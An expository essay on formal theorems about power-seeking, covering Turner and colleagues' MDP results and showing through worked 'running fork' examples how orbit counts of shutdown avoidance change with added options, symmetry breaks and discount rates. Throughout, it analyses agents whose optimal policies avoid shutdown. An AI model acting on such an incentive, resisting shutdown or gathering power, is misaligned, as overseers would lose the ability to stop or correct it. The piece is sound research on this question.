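# Which changes to an environment preserve power-seeking incentives in formal models

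## Background: how the models count the goals that favour power

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping their options open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain means raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which makes many intelligent agents likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

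Bostrom's sentence covers a range of goals and a range of situations. Later researchers have made the range of goals exact by fixing one environment and counting the possible goals for which an agent does best to keep its options open. The range of situations is harder to specify, because whether a count from one environment holds in another depends on what changed between them. Bostrom did not expect the instrumental means he described to be useful in every situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent, and an agent that arrives after its competitors have secured the accessible resources may find nothing left to take.

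The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which responds to a dispute about intelligent machines. Some researchers expected such machines to seek power, while others thought this expectation merely projected human instincts onto software. Without relying on psychology, Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which the agent can shut down have those symmetries.

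### States, rewards and optimal policies

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finitely many states. An MDP describes an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only if the modeller includes it in the state.

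An end state (Turner and colleagues write "terminal state") is a state the agent cannot leave, whatever it does. Modellers usually represent shutdown as an end state. An agent that has shut down keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward at every step, forever, so a goal can favour shutdown if the reward there is high enough.

The model represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. In the 2019 theorems, the reward function is the goal, and the agent pursues it without error. Equating the two is less accurate for trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) cautions that training a system with a reward does not ensure that the system will optimise that reward in new conditions.

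A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, the models add up the rewards each one earns, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward three steps away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.5, and about 97 per cent as much at γ = 0.99. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total, and every reward function has at least one optimal policy.

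As γ approaches 1, the rewards an agent receives along the way matter less and the rewards where it ends up matter more. In the limit, only the average reward per step over the long run matters, so the reward of a state that the agent visits once and never returns to has no effect.

### The running fork

A small environment, which we call the running fork, illustrates what the theorems count. The agent begins at a start state with two actions. "Shut down" leads to the shutdown state, which is an end state. "Continue" leads to a waypoint, where the agent picks one of two other end states, A or B. Turner and Tadepalli use the same structure in a Pac-Man example: if the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end with a cherry or an apple.

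Suppose the agent maximises average reward. The start and the waypoint drop out, and only the three end states matter. Take the values 10, 5 and 0 and hand them out in every possible way:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Continue, then A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Continue, then A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Continue, then B |
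| 0 | 5 | 10 | Continue, then B |

Continuing is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two of the three end states, and each end state is best in two cases.

Any three different values give the same four out of six as 10, 5 and 0. If two values are tied, as in 10, 10 and 0, there are only three distinct ways to assign them. In one, shutdown gets the 0 and continuing is strictly better. In the other two, the agent can get 10 whether it shuts down or continues.

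The count can also be stated as a probability. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that the rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). Each of the three end states then has a one-in-three chance of having the largest reward, so the probability that continuing is best is 2/3. This is again true for any continuous distribution.

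When the discount rate γ is below 1, the waypoint's reward also counts. Shutting down earns R(shutdown) per step, while continuing earns (1 − γ) × R(waypoint) + γ × the larger of R(A) and R(B). At γ = 0.99, the waypoint's reward has only one per cent of the weight, so the count for average reward is a reasonable approximation.

### What "most goals" means

The six rows of the table form an orbit. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by assigning its values to the states in every possible order. Strictly, the reordering covers every state of the environment. The fork has five states, so five different values make an orbit of 120 reward functions. Under average reward, 80 of them favour continuing and 40 favour shutdown, the same two-to-one ratio as in the table.

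In the technical sense used here, "most" goals favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. In one respect this is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tie satisfies it. Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened the definition with a multiplier n, requiring that at least n times as many members favour the first option as favour the second. For the fork, n is 2.

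In another respect the definition is very strong, because it must hold in every orbit, whichever reward function one starts from. It holds in the fork because, if shutting down is strictly best under some reward function, swapping the values of shutdown and A makes continuing strictly best. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many goals favour continuing as favour shutdown. The swap does not always work in reverse, because if B has the top value, the agent still heads for B after the values of shutdown and A are exchanged. The general theorems replace this swap with the condition that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller.

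These counts are not probabilities. If an observer is 90 per cent sure that the agent has the goal in the table's top row, and 10 per cent sure that it has the goal in the bottom row, the observer should expect shutdown with probability 0.9. An orbit can also start from a distribution over reward functions, so one can shuffle the end states in this belief in all six ways. Two of the resulting beliefs make shutdown the likelier outcome, and four make continuing likelier. This is the same majority as before, and it does not change the probability of shutdown under the observer's actual belief.

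Turner and colleagues' count weights every member of an orbit equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Whether equal weights are a sensible guide to real goals is disputed. For an IID distribution, the claim about most goals becomes an inequality between probabilities. Shuffling the states gives the same distribution back, so the orbit has a single member, and "at least half of the orbit" can only mean that one. The 2/3 in the fork therefore depends on an assumption about where goals come from. The count of four out of six doesn't require that assumption, so we can also predict less from it.

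### POWER

Turner and colleagues wanted a measure of how much power a state gives an agent, as well as a count of goals. They adopted a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and turned it into an average. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy earns under R from state s onwards, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The factor in front converts the total into a per-step value. Without it, the totals would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

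They work the formula out for three states, with every reward an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1.

The agent has no choice in the shutdown state. It collects the same reward forever, and that reward is a single uniform draw with a mean of 1/2, so POWER is 1/2 whatever the discount rate.

The best of the three states is one of a connected pair. The agent can stay where it is forever, or move to the other state and stay there, so its reward per step is the larger of two random draws. Two random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, so the higher point is at 2/3 on average. POWER is therefore 2/3, again at every discount rate.

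The middle state also has a neighbour, but the agent cannot remain in the neighbour. It can stay put, or it can hop back and forth. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent therefore enjoys it only at every other step. Write x for the reward of the middle state and y for that of the neighbour. Hopping earns y at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and x at the steps between, which comes to (y + γx) / (1 + γ) per step. Staying earns x, and x is the same as (x + γx) / (1 + γ). The better of the two is (the larger of x and y, plus γx) / (1 + γ). Averaging gives

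POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. It lies strictly between 1/2 and 2/3 for every discount rate between 0 and 1, so the three states stay in the same order.

In the running fork, the same arithmetic gives shutdown a POWER of 1/2 and the waypoint, where the agent can choose the better of A and B, a POWER of 2/3. The start has POWER 3/4 in the limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent can still get the largest of three draws. Both moves from the start therefore reduce POWER. Continuing still counts as the power-seeking move because, under Turner and colleagues' definition, an action seeks more POWER than an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with more of it.

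The number 2/3 is both the probability that continuing is best and the average reward that an optimal agent can secure from the waypoint, but these are different quantities. They are equal here because the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, POWER at the waypoint would rise to 6.67 while the probability would stay at 2/3. A lopsided distribution can even reverse the ranking of states by POWER. For example, if the only possible reward function assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. The theorems about POWER, like those about optimal actions, therefore hold for most members of an orbit and not for every distribution.

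### Three things that a change can leave intact

A change to an environment can preserve the incentive to seek power in three senses. Each goal may keep its best action. The majority of goals may still favour the same action, though individual goals may have switched sides. Or the states may keep their order when ranked by POWER. The running example of the fork is enough to show that these three senses differ.

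If shutdown and A swap places, the agent can enter A directly, while shutdown and B lie behind the waypoint. Goals with their 10 on shutdown switch from favouring the direct exit to favouring continuing, and goals with their 10 on A switch from continuing to the direct exit. The best first move changes for four of the six goals in the table, but four goals still favour continuing and two favour the direct exit.

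POWER can rank options differently from the majority of goals because it is an average, which a few goals with a great deal at stake can shift. For example, suppose the agent in the original fork has one of two goals. With probability 2/3, its reward function is 6 on shutdown, 5 on A and 0 on B. With probability 1/3, it is 20 on B and 0 elsewhere. Under average reward, shutting down is best with probability 2/3, but POWER is 4 at shutdown and 10 at the waypoint. If an obstacle makes attempts to reach B succeed only one time in twenty and otherwise land the agent in A, POWER at the waypoint drops to about 3.7, below the 4 at shutdown. The POWER ranking reverses even though the best first move for each goal stays the same.

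Turner and colleagues give their own example with uniform rewards. One move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the move to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. Seeking POWER is therefore not optimal for most goals in that environment. They use the example to correct the suspicion that optimal agents seek POWER by definition.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out a similar gap in Bostrom's original sentence, which moves from what would be valuable for an agent to have to what the agent is likely to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is not going to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction, between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.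 POWER concerns only realization, because it measures how well an agent could do once it is in a state and leaves out what the agent gives up to get there. Counts of optimal actions account for what the agent gives up, so they are better evidence about behaviour, at least for agents that optimise.

### A statistic over goals and the drive of one agent

All of these quantities hold one environment fixed and vary the goal, whereas the word "drive" suggests a tendency within a single system. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, chose the word for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, called these subgoals drives because they appear in a wide variety of systems, then likened them to human and animal drives, as tendencies that a system will act on unless something contradicts them. Appearing in many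 systems is a property of a population, but acting on a subgoal unless something intervenes is a property of an individual system, and includes what it would do in conditions it has not yet met. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) blurs this distinction when it glosses convergence as a "default tendency" for agents with most possible final goals, at least if they are instrumentally rational.

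Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist. Filing a tax return is useful for many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. They file because of the laws where they live and the penalties for not filing.

Three versions of the fork show how far a population and an individual can diverge. In each version, the agent can enter a different end state directly and must pass through the waypoint to reach the other two. The rows group agents by the end state they value most.

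| End state the goal values most | Direct exit is shutdown | Direct exit is A | Direct exit is B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | Shut down | Continue, then shut down | Continue, then shut down |
| A | Continue | Exit to A | Continue |
| B | Continue | Continue | Exit to B |

In each of the three environments (columns), two thirds of the goals (rows) favour continuing, but no goal favours it in all three. No agent has a standing disposition to keep its options open, because each one goes wherever its favourite end state is.

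An agent that values A or B most avoids shutdown in all three columns, because its favourite remains within reach and its reward function has not changed. So two thirds of the goals in this family produce a lasting aversion to shutdown, but none produces a lasting preference for keeping options open. Anyone who claims that a drive towards power persists across situations has to specify which behaviour persists and what stays fixed in the agent while the environment changes.

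Thorstad argues that an individual agent acts on the values it has, so an observer cannot directly infer much about what it will do from the fact that most reshufflings of those values would favour survival. He thinks the count could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the reshuffled goals. That depends on how the agent learned its values, and the 2019 model contains no learning.

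Bostrom's closing warning also concerns one agent in two situations. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If destroying humanity would yield more, the agent's conduct would change at once, even though its goal had not. An agent that gathers power or behaves well for instrumental reasons does so only while its circumstances make that useful.

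The theorems count the share of goals that favour power in a given environment. It is harder to count the share of environments in which a given goal favours power. Gallow knows of a very natural way to spread probability over an agent's desires, but of none for the space of all the decisions it could face. Some of his results hold in every decision, so they don't need one. The rest depend on which decisions one thinks an agent is likely to meet. Without an agreed measure over environments, the workable method is to change an environment in one definite way and count the goals that favour power again.

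## Relabelling states and adding options

Renaming the states of an environment doesn't change what the agent does if each state keeps its reward under the new name. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this as a lemma and rely on it throughout. If the rewards stay attached to the old names instead, individual goals can change which option they favour, as four of the six did when shutdown and A swapped places in the fork. The number of goals in the orbit that favour each option stays the same, because the orbit already contains every way of assigning the rewards to states. A count over an orbit therefore depends only on which states lead to which, and how reliably.

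Unlike relabelling, adding options changes the shape of the environment. The central results of Turner and colleagues compare two parts of one environment, such as the two branches of a fork, but they also apply to adding options. If two branches match exactly, then by symmetry as many goals favour one as the other. After one branch is extended, it still contains a copy of the other. Under conditions that vary by theorem, no orbit then has a majority of goals that favour the unchanged branch.

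### What counts as a copy

In these theorems, an option is a visit distribution, which lists the expected number of steps the agent spends in each state under a given policy and starting state, with later steps discounted by γ. In the running fork example, an agent that shuts down immediately spends one step at the start and γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) discounted steps in shutdown. A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing the distribution with the highest sum from a finite set.

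Menu A contains a copy of menu B if swapping some states in pairs turns every list on B into a list on A. The match must be exact, so a list that puts 0.9 on a state is not a copy of a list that puts 1 on it.

Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER. If one state's menu contains a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most goals, at every discount rate. The copy may leave out any list that no reward function makes the single best choice.

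In Turner and colleagues' three-state POWER example, a state in the connected pair offers both of the middle state's options, staying put and hopping back and forth, and also lets the agent move across and stay there. Swapping each state with its counterpart maps the middle state's options onto two of the connected state's three. The connected state had more POWER when the rewards were independent uniform draws, and the proposition extends that ranking to most members of every orbit. The remaining option is the single best choice for some reward functions, so the reverse claim, that the middle state has at least as much POWER for most goals, is false whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

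The ranking holds only for two states at a time. Under most goals the dead end has less POWER than the middle state, and under most goals the middle state has less than the connected one, but the two majorities may consist of different goals. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that it therefore doesn't follow that all three states are ranked in that order under most goals.

### The pairing argument

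The earlier fork example is the simplest case of the proof. Swapping the values of shutdown and A there turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. The general proof uses the same idea and is only a few lines long.

Let small(R) be the best value the agent can get from the smaller menu under the reward function R, and let large(R) be the best value it can get from the larger menu. Let R′ be the reward function we get by applying the swap to R.

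1. Apply the swap to the options and the rewards together. No value changes, so the copy of the smaller menu is worth as much under R′ as the original was worth under R.
2. The copy is part of the larger menu, and a larger menu is never worth less than a part of it. So small(R) ≤ large(R′).
3. Doing the swap twice restores the original rewards, so R stands to R′ exactly as R′ stands to R. The same reasoning therefore gives small(R′) ≤ large(R).
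4. Suppose the smaller menu is strictly better under R, so that large(R) < small(R). Putting the pieces together, small(R′) ≤ large(R) < small(R) ≤ large(R′), and the larger menu is strictly better under R′.
5. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap. Every goal that favours the smaller menu therefore has a partner of its own that favours the larger, and the larger menu has at least as many supporters in the orbit.

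With 10 on shutdown, 5 on A and 0 on B, the chain in step 4 reads 5 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

The definition of a copy requires the relabelling to consist of swaps because step 3 relies on getting the original rewards back when the relabelling is applied twice. Rotating three states twice would not restore them, so step 3 could fail. For POWER, the proof replaces R with a distribution over reward functions and each value with its average, and the same chain holds.

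The argument does not depend on a goal's content, so it applies to every orbit, and a goal's partner can be one that nobody would give to a machine.

### From states to actions

POWER measures how well the agent could do from a state, but the agent has to choose an action. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. It applies when the options that begin with the first action include a copy of the options that begin with the second. The proposition has two conclusions, and each also needs a condition on which states the agent can reach.

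The first conclusion is that, for most goals, the action with the larger menu leads on average to at least as much POWER as the other action. This requires that the agent cannot return to the original state after taking the action with the smaller menu. If it could return, it might then take the other action, and the smaller menu would leave out that option because it includes only policies that take the same action on every visit to the state.

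The second conclusion is that, for most goals, the action that leads to the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as the other. This requires that the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of them. Otherwise, a third action that led to some of the same states could be better than both, and the swap would change the third action's value as well.

The proposition is strong because both conclusions hold at every discount rate, but it is hard to use because it requires an exact match. It does not apply even to the running fork example, where shutting down takes the agent straight from the start to an end state, while continuing takes it through a waypoint first. Swapping states cannot turn a list with entries for two states into a list with entries for three.

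Adding a powering-down state between the start and shutdown fixes this by making both branches take the same number of steps. The extra state gives the agent no new choice. Once the branches have equal length, swapping the powering-down state with the waypoint, and shutdown with A, turns the shutdown option into an option on the other branch. The agent cannot return to the start and no third action interferes, so continuing is optimal for most goals at every discount rate.

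Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase at once strictly reduces the robot's options, which they say "suggests" that optimal policies should tend not to do it. The caution is sensible because, in a realistic room, getting past the fragments might take a few more or fewer steps than getting past the vase. They describe the symmetries behind both propositions as "hard-to-satisfy" and offer the next theorem as the one that fits many of the environments researchers use.

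### Where agents end up

If the agent maximises average reward, a few steps of delay make no difference, so the lists can be much simpler. They only need to record the share of time the agent spends in each state over the long run. If the agent comes to rest in A, its list has a 1 for A and a 0 for every other state. If it alternates between two states forever, its list has a half for each of them. Turner and colleagues call these lists recurrent state distributions, but we call them long-run patterns here.

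Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from the same state. If the first set contains a copy of the second, then for most goals the first is at least as likely to include an optimal pattern. The theorem also requires that every remaining pattern that could be uniquely best avoid all the states that the two sets use.

An example shows why the theorem needs that condition. From the start, an agent can shut down, go to A, or take a gamble that lands it in A or B with equal probability. Shutdown and A are each a single end state, so each is a copy of the other. If the values 10, 6 and 0 are assigned to shutdown, A and B in all six possible ways, shutdown is best in three cases, A in two and the gamble in one. Shutdown is best more often than A because swapping their values doesn't always make A best. When shutdown is worth 6, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10,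 shutdown beats the gamble by 6 to 5. After the swap, A is worth 6 but the gamble is worth 8, so the gamble is best. The gamble shares a state with A but none with shutdown, and the condition excludes this kind of overlap.

Corollary 6.14 avoids the problem by comparing one long-run pattern with all the others, so the condition about overlap is automatically satisfied. Suppose the agent can reach, with certainty, at least two states in which it could remain forever. Then, for any one of these states and for most goals, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal in the long run as staying there. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false.

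The corollary is about where the agent stays, and it allows the agent to pass through other states. Turner and colleagues use the example of a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. For most goals, idling there forever is not optimal, but the robot may well cross that spot on the way to somewhere else. An agent cannot leave shutdown, however, so one that does best to end up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments that represent it as an end state.

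The Pac-Man example has the same structure on a larger scale. Going left means immediate death and leads only to a single "game over" state, whereas the other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns reachable. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to go another way, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

However, the corollary applies to any single end state, not just shutdown. In the fork, most goals also make it optimal not to end in A, and the same is true of B. Most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown because shutdown is one state and there are several alternatives, so the result depends on how many states the modeller uses to represent shutdown.

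The theorem describes where agents end up, so it doesn't determine their first step when several routes lead to the same places. In that case, the route with more POWER may be a detour. When a fork's branches lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, knowing where an agent ends up does tell us its first action, because that action determines which set it can still reach. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

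They also expect the required copies to be common, because many environments for reinforcement learning are regular. Suppose a robot can move about in three similar rooms. Its position consists of a room number and a place within the room, so the long-run patterns fall into three matching sets. If one one-way door leads to a single room and another leads to the other two, the required swap is an exchange of room numbers, and the door to two rooms leads to more of these patterns. This holds whatever the rooms contain, as long as they match.

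### How much each added option counts

A bare majority is a weak guarantee. Turner and colleagues asked whether the incentive would be stronger if a million different swaps satisfied the theorem rather than just one. They conjectured that a branch with 500 times as many options should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli proved the conjecture in 2022. Their result depends on how many separate copies of a smaller set of options a larger set contains. The larger set contains n copies if there are n swaps that each turn the smaller set into part of the larger and leave the other copies where they are. If the swaps also leave the full menu unchanged, then in every orbit at least n times as many goals strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller.

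The number of swaps alone does not measure the strength of the incentive, because different swaps can produce the same copy. In the fork, one swap exchanges shutdown with A, and another also exchanges the start with the waypoint. Under average reward both produce the same copy, so the second does not strengthen the incentive. An environment with many irrelevant states would have many such swaps but no stronger incentive.

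Their Theorem 3.6 states the conditions the proof requires. For every goal that favours the smaller set, there must be n swaps that make it favour the larger. The resulting goals must be among those under consideration, and no two swaps may produce the same goal, even from different starting goals. The swaps then produce n separate groups, each the same size as the original group, so together they contain n times as many goals.

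Turner and Tadepalli construct a decision rule that violates the last requirement. The rule has six settings and chooses between death and two kinds of fruit. Three settings lead to death, and either of two swaps turns any of these into a setting that leads to fruit. The six results coincide in pairs, so only three distinct settings lead to fruit, and the ratio of fruit settings to death settings is one to one rather than two to one. This overlap cannot occur when an agent in the fork picks the end state with the highest reward, because the location of the highest reward shows which swap produced it.

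Adding a third end state, C, behind the waypoint gives shutdown three separate counterparts. Four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these give shutdown the highest value, and the other 18 give it to A, B or C. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour continuing, so continuing is best for three quarters of the orbit. In general, with n copies, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours the larger set or is indifferent, and this fork meets the bound exactly.

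Adding k end states behind the waypoint gives 3 + k end states in all, and the agent can reach 2 + k of them only by continuing. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is best with probability (2 + k)/(3 + k).

| End states added (k) | End states behind the waypoint | Probability that continuing is best |
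| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 7 | 9 | 9/10 |
| 97 | 99 | 99/100 |

If an agent maximises average reward and nothing else changes, adding an end state behind the waypoint can switch its preference from shutdown to continuing, but never the reverse. An agent that already did best by continuing still does, because it can still reach every end state it could before. An agent that preferred shutdown switches only if the new state is worth more to it than shutdown. When C joins A and B, one goal in twelve makes this switch, which raises the share of goals that favour continuing from 2/3 to 3/4. Of the changes in this section, only adding a reachable end state keeps the incentive for every individual goal that had it, as well as for the majority.

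The size of the effect depends on treating each new state's reward as a separate random draw. If Pac-Man wants an apple but doesn't care which one, a second apple adds an end state to the model without raising the probability that the agent will find something better than shutdown. A hundred new end states raise that probability to 102/103 only if the agent's goal could distinguish among all of them.

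The guaranteed multiplier is also rounded down to a whole number. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, with reward depending on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. They compare the reachable screens that require the player to have left the first room with those that do not. There are far more of the first kind, because leaving allows more combinations of points, items and rooms. Before rounding, the multiplier is the number of screens of the first kind divided by the number of the second. If there were 29 screens of the first kind for every ten of the second, the theorem would guarantee only two to one, because the remaining nine do not make another complete copy of the ten.

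### One agent in many arrangements

So far we have fixed the environment and varied the goals. The renaming lemma lets us instead fix the goals and vary the environment. What follows is our inference from that lemma, not a theorem in either paper.

Swapping the options and the rewards together changes nothing, so swapping only the rewards has the same effect as keeping the rewards fixed and applying the reverse swap to the options. Shuffling an agent's rewards in a fixed environment therefore affects its choice in the same way as keeping its rewards and shuffling the positions of the states.

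Suppose an agent values one end state at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0, wherever they are placed. The fork has one direct exit and two positions behind the waypoint, so there are six ways to place the three end states. The agent takes the direct exit in the two arrangements that put its favourite there, and continues to the waypoint in the other four. Counting one agent across six environments therefore gives the same four out of six as the original count of six agents in one environment.

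The same translation works for every count in this section. For any reward function, at least as many arrangements of the environment make the larger branch strictly better as make the smaller branch strictly better, and at least n times as many if there are n copies. Ties among the rewards make some arrangements equivalent for the agent, but they don't change these ratios, because each member of the orbit then corresponds to the same number of arrangements.

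This partly addresses the half of Bostrom's sentence about a wide range of situations. Even without a natural measure over all decisions, the arrangements of a single environment form an obvious list, and the theorems count over that list.

But this reading reveals a tendency to pass up whatever is at the direct exit, rather than an aversion to shutdown. Shutdown is at the direct exit in only two of the six arrangements. Across those two, each agent continues either both times or neither time, depending on what it wants, so "four out of six" does not describe any agent's behavior there.

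Real changes also differ from random shuffles. A company that moves a delivery robot to another warehouse changes the aisles and loading bays, but it does not swap "switched off" with "parcel delivered" and leave everything else in place. Many of the shuffles in an orbit correspond to nothing anyone could build, and many real changes add or remove passages, which no shuffle does. People who design an environment can also choose its arrangement. If they know the agent's most preferred outcome, they could put it at the direct exit every time, and the agent would never continue.

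The count is a reasonable guide to one agent's behaviour only if the observer has no reason to think one placement of the outcomes is more likely than another. Getting a probability from the original count requires the same symmetry assumption, but about the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. Those who reject the assumption for goals may still accept it for some surroundings, such as a maze whose builder placed the exits at random, but it is hard to defend for an off switch.

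### Where the symmetry fails

The theorems give sufficient conditions, so they do not determine whether the majority survives, disappears or reverses in an environment that lacks the symmetry. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make the similarity requirement hard to meet, and they leave sets of options that are only "almost similar" to future work. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise.

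A small change to the fork can break the exact condition. Suppose the agent gets the end state it picks at the waypoint only nine times in ten, and otherwise gets the other one, while shutdown still works every time. Relabelling states can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the continuing branch no longer contains a copy of shutdown.

With the values 10, 5 and 0, the count does not change. Continuing is worth 9 to an agent that assigns 5 to shutdown, so four of the six goals still favour continuing. With 10, 9.5 and 0, the result reverses. An agent that assigns 9.5 to shutdown prefers it to a gamble worth 9, so four of the six goals favour shutting down. The reversal occurs in every orbit whose middle value is more than nine tenths of the way from the lowest to the highest.

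A slip rate of one in ten is enough to break the guarantee for every orbit. But under independent uniform rewards, it lowers the probability that continuing is best only from 2/3 to 19/30, or about 63 per cent. This gives some support to the expectation that the conclusions generalise, at least for an observer who thinks uniform rewards fairly represent the possible goals, but not for one who thinks the likely goals are those on which shutdown is nearly as good as the best outcome.

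A branch can also be larger without offering more choice. For example, the waypoint and its end states could be replaced with three states that the agent must visit in a fixed loop forever. The continuing branch would then have three times as many lasting states as shutdown, but only one long-run pattern, worth the average of the three rewards. If three of the four lasting states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, shutdown is best in three of the four possible assignments, because the loop averages 2/3 whenever it contains the 0, while shutdown is worth 1. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, continuing is best in three of the four, a reversal that counting states would not predict.

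Apart from shutdown, Corollary 6.14 requires only one state that the agent can reach with certainty and remain in, however irregular the rest of the environment is. This is a much weaker condition than requiring exact copies of anything complicated, which an environment with randomly generated transition probabilities would almost never contain. Both failures above lack such a state. If we add one reliable end state behind the faulty waypoint, or let the agent stop at one point on the loop, then once again no orbit has a majority for shutdown.

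## Changing the time horizon, the route and whether moves can be undone

An agent's discount rate γ can affect the incentive to seek power as much as the number of options in the environment does. Turner and colleagues titled the first version of their paper *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, where "farsighted" means having a γ close to 1. Less patient agents face the same choices but weigh them differently, and for some of them the majority in favour of continuing shrinks or reverses.

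### From the next step to the long run

In the running fork, continuing earns a mixture of the waypoint's reward, with weight 1 − γ, and the better of A and B, with weight γ. Suppose the rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. A uniform draw falls below any number x in that range with probability x, so the probability that the mixture beats the shutdown reward is just the mixture's average. The waypoint averages 1/2 and the better of A and B averages 2/3, which gives

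P(continuing is best) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

As γ approaches 0, the agent compares only the two next states, shutdown and the waypoint, and each is equally likely to be optimal. The theory uses the limit because at exactly 0 the agent would count only its current state's reward, so every policy would be optimal. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves more generally that if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards are IID, all the actions at a state are equally likely to be optimal in this limit.

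Shortsighted agents may still avoid shutdown most of the time. If the starting state led directly to ten different states and one was shutdown, nine in ten of these agents would go to one of the others. But they would avoid each of the other nine states just as often, regardless of how many end states it led to.

Raising γ can change which action is optimal for a given goal. An agent that assigns 6 to shutdown, 0 to the waypoint, 10 to A and 5 to B earns 10γ per step by continuing, so it shuts down if γ is below 0.6 and continues if γ is above. According to the first version of the 2019 paper, the whole incentive depends on changes of this kind. In deterministic environments with IID rewards, one action is somewhere more likely to be optimal than another if and only if some option's probability of being optimal varies with γ.

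The length of the route matters in the same way. If the agent must pass through n states before it reaches A or B, the probability that continuing is best becomes 1/2 + γⁿ/6.

| Discount rate | 1 state on the way | 10 states | 100 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.558 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.665 | 0.651 | 0.561 |
| 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.651 |

This qualifies a claim in the first version. Turner and colleagues considered a grid with eleven states in which an agent could remain, one of them representing shutdown, and found that avoiding shutdown is better for ten elevenths of goals. They added that if the agent would be forced into shutdown unless it acted first, prevention would be better for the same share of goals "no matter how complex the preventative action". That is correct in the limit of no discounting, where a finite delay doesn't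 reduce the value of what follows. At a fixed discount rate, a long enough precaution loses more reward than it preserves for many of those goals.

### Why results for every discount rate need more symmetry

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every discount rate, but Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 hold only for agents that maximise average reward. The uniform formula makes this restriction look unnecessary, since continuing is ahead in the fork at every γ above 0. Other rewards tell against it. Place the values 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 on shutdown, the waypoint, A and B in all 24 possible ways:

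| Discount rate | Placements that favour continuing | Placements that favour shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.25 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.25 to 0.6 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 14 | 10 |
| Above 0.9 | 16 | 8 |

At moderate discount rates the majority favors shutdown instead, because an agent that continues must first pass through the waypoint, while shutdown has no intermediate stop. At γ = 0.5 the waypoint carries half the weight, and a reward of 0 there outweighs the benefit of choosing between A and B later.

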